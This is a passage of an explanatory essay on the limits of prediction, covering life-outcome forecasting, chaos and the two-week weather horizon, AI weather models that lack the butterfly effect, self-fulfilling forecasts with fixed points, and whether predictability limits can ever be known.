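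A forecast of a rare event can be useful even with an R² of 0.05. Suppose a fifth of families have a 15% risk of eviction and the rest have a 2.5% risk, so that 5% face eviction overall. A forecaster who knew each family's risk would have an R² of only about 0.05, but could identify the families with six times the risk of the others, which could be very useful to a housing charity. The figure of 0.2 for grades is harder to explain this way, because grades are not a rare yes-or-no event.

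Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately chose many families whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy early childhood. After she was 9, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school. The table shows three other children, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

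| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | For one term he did online school in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her family a home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

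Charles's trouble came after the data ended, so no survey at age 9 could have recorded it. His mother soon banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. The survey could have included questions about Lola's helpers but didn't, and its questions about Hennessey's mother were too crude.

Lundberg and colleagues count all three as sources of irreducible error, which they define as the variation among people who gave identical answers to every question. The rest is learning error, the gap between a prediction and the true average for those people. Collecting more variables reduces the first kind of error but can increase the second. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to estimate the average for most combinations from similar people, and the teams had grades for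 only 2,121 children to learn from.

This also limits what we can infer from the teams' agreement. All the teams had the same variables and the same small number of cases, so they could have shared a large learning error. The interviews don't show how much of the failure came from each source, and their explanations were given after the fact. The lead interviewers didn't know the grades, but the families knew how things had turned out. Other children may also have lost a parent without their grades suffering. Whatever the exact causes, Bella's and Charles's cases show that a great deal can happen in six years.

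### The weather horizon

A system can be unpredictable even if it involves no chance or human choice. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied equations for a moving fluid in which the present completely determines the future. He found that two almost identical starting states could develop into very different ones. A forecaster who has the right equations but measures the starting state with a small error will eventually be badly wrong.

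With the simplest kind of chaos, better measurements can always extend the forecast. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds ten more. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in its smallest features grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement would then add less time than the last. If the first added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, even unlimited improvements would add only ten days in total. Researchers call this kind of limit the real butterfly effect.

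The usual estimate of the horizon is about two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. A 2019 study with modern models found that cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Penn State's account of that study quotes co-author Kerry Emanuel as saying that Lorenz had proved a limit that holds "even in principle", which is too strong if it means a proof about the real atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged, and the newer estimates depend on how well the models represent small-scale weather.

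AI weather models have reopened the question of how much can be predicted. They learn from about 40 years of past weather and now match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. An earlier estimate was that forecasting this way would require about 10³⁰ years of data. But *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models lack the butterfly effect. When researchers make tiny changes to the starting conditions, the differences between physics-based forecasts grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while those between AI forecasts grow slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds a similar failure in four recent AI models that forecast probabilities.

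Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the weather. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on all the variables reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. The second model had learned the average effect of the fast variables without following each one.

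The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI system with separate versions for different time steps. The version with one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version behaved more like a physics-based model but was useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may instead be due to the hourly version taking 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to build up.

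Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting weather to make forecasts by GraphCast, another AI model, match what happened over the following two weeks. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of later weather, and the results stayed useful for 27.5 days. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, because otherwise no starting conditions could have produced such forecasts.

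Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since choosing the starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. It may also be easier to steer a model without the butterfly effect along a known path for a month than to predict the real atmosphere that far ahead. The result is a good reason to doubt that anyone has proved a two-week limit, but it is weak evidence that useful 30-day forecasts of daily weather are possible.

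### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, voters, depositors and governments can respond to predictions about themselves. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but 0.2% of voters switch to the underdog for every percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A pollster who publishes a forecast of 60% will be wrong, because 2% of voters will switch and the candidate will get 58%.

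Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a public forecast can be right even if publishing it changes the result. Let g(x) be the result if the pollster publishes x. If x and g(x) both lie between 0 and 100%, and g has no sudden jumps, then g(x) = x for at least one forecast. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at one of those ends or somewhere in between. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. In the example, a pollster who publishes the fixed point, 58.3%, will be right.

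By the theorem, such a forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how people will react to every forecast the pollster might publish. It may not exist if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in the reaction. Suppose a prediction market lists a contract that pays $1 if a bank fails, and the government rescues the bank if the price reaches 50 cents. The chance of failure is 80% without a rescue and 10% with one. No price can then match the chance of failure, because any price below 50 cents is too low and any price of 50 cents or more is too high.

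If the chance instead fell in a straight line, from 80% at a price of zero to 10% at a price of a dollar, the consistent price would be 47 cents. That price would equal the true chance but be almost useless for predicting what will happen, with an expected Brier score of 0.249. Without a price for the government to react to, someone who knew the chance was 80% would average 0.16. A public forecast can therefore make an outcome harder to predict.

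A market can also have more than one fixed point. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if the price is above 50 cents and otherwise leave it in the bank, and the bank is 95% likely to fail if they withdraw and 5% likely to fail if they don't. Prices of 5 and 95 cents are then both correct once traders have settled on them. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the bank's accounts couldn't tell from them which price traders would settle on.

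*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants in all, that used the same kind of music market to test whether false information about a song's popularity can become true. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not stay inverted, so the participants' own tastes still had some effect.

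### Whether anyone can know that a limit has been reached

Irreducible uncertainty depends on which information is specified, and Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can know when a limit has been reached. They split the error of a prediction into four parts:

- errors in measuring the things used to make the prediction
- errors in measuring the outcome
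- the difference between the model and the true relationship
- randomness that no knowledge could remove.

Researchers see only the total, so to find the size of the last part, they would have to eliminate the other three and know that they had done so. But the facts that might help predict a life are practically endless, and nobody knows which of them researchers will eventually be able to measure. Yan and Rahal mention data on how genes switch on and off, which have only recently become practical to collect, and newer studies that use government records or essays written in childhood. New data like these may make it easy to predict a result that now counts as irreducible.

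This objection applies even to the most controlled studies. In Martin and colleagues' simulation, the ceiling of 0.60 holds for someone who knows the starting account and the product's reproduction number. Someone who also knew the random numbers the computer would use could predict every cascade exactly. To anyone else, those numbers would look like pure chance, however long they studied them. Lundberg and colleagues say that their irreducible error is fixed only by their choice of variables and outcome. It would shrink if the survey asked better questions.

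How much can be predicted also depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether someone will ever have a child than when. Sornette (2025) gives an example from physics in *Mastering Uncertainty*. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, but a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. He argues that much of what people call unpredictable reflects ignorance or a badly chosen question, and that there are warning signs before financial crashes even if their exact dates can't be known. He cites his own group's warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before falls in Chinese shares. A list of successes is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many warnings weren't followed by a fall in prices.

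The objection defeats the broadest claims, including the Music Lab conclusion that the limits hold whatever information a person has. But some limits can still be known. The Brier floor follows arithmetically from any set of true chances, whatever information they are based on. We can also compare forecasters on the same questions without knowing the floor, because it is the same for all of them.

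A successful prediction also sets a lower limit on how predictable an outcome is. If a model explains 48% of the variance in retweets on new data, retweets are at least roughly that predictable from the information it used. A failure doesn't set an upper limit, even when 160 teams all fail, because they may all have lacked the same thing.

Researchers can still establish an upper limit on how well a given body of information predicts an outcome if they can repeat the process while holding that information fixed. The Music Lab experiment did this with its eight worlds. The songs and the general audience were the same in all eight, so no forecaster who knew only those could tell in which world a song would do well. Lives and elections happen only once, so researchers can't test them this way. For these, the best available evidence is how accuracy changes when researchers add variables, cases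 or better methods one at a time, and Yan and Rahal recommend experiments of this kind.

Limits derived from a theory, such as the weather horizon, are only as reliable as the theory. If small errors in the atmosphere grow and spread as Lorenz supposed, no affordable network of weather stations will make daily forecasts useful months ahead. Better observations and models can help test whether errors behave this way.
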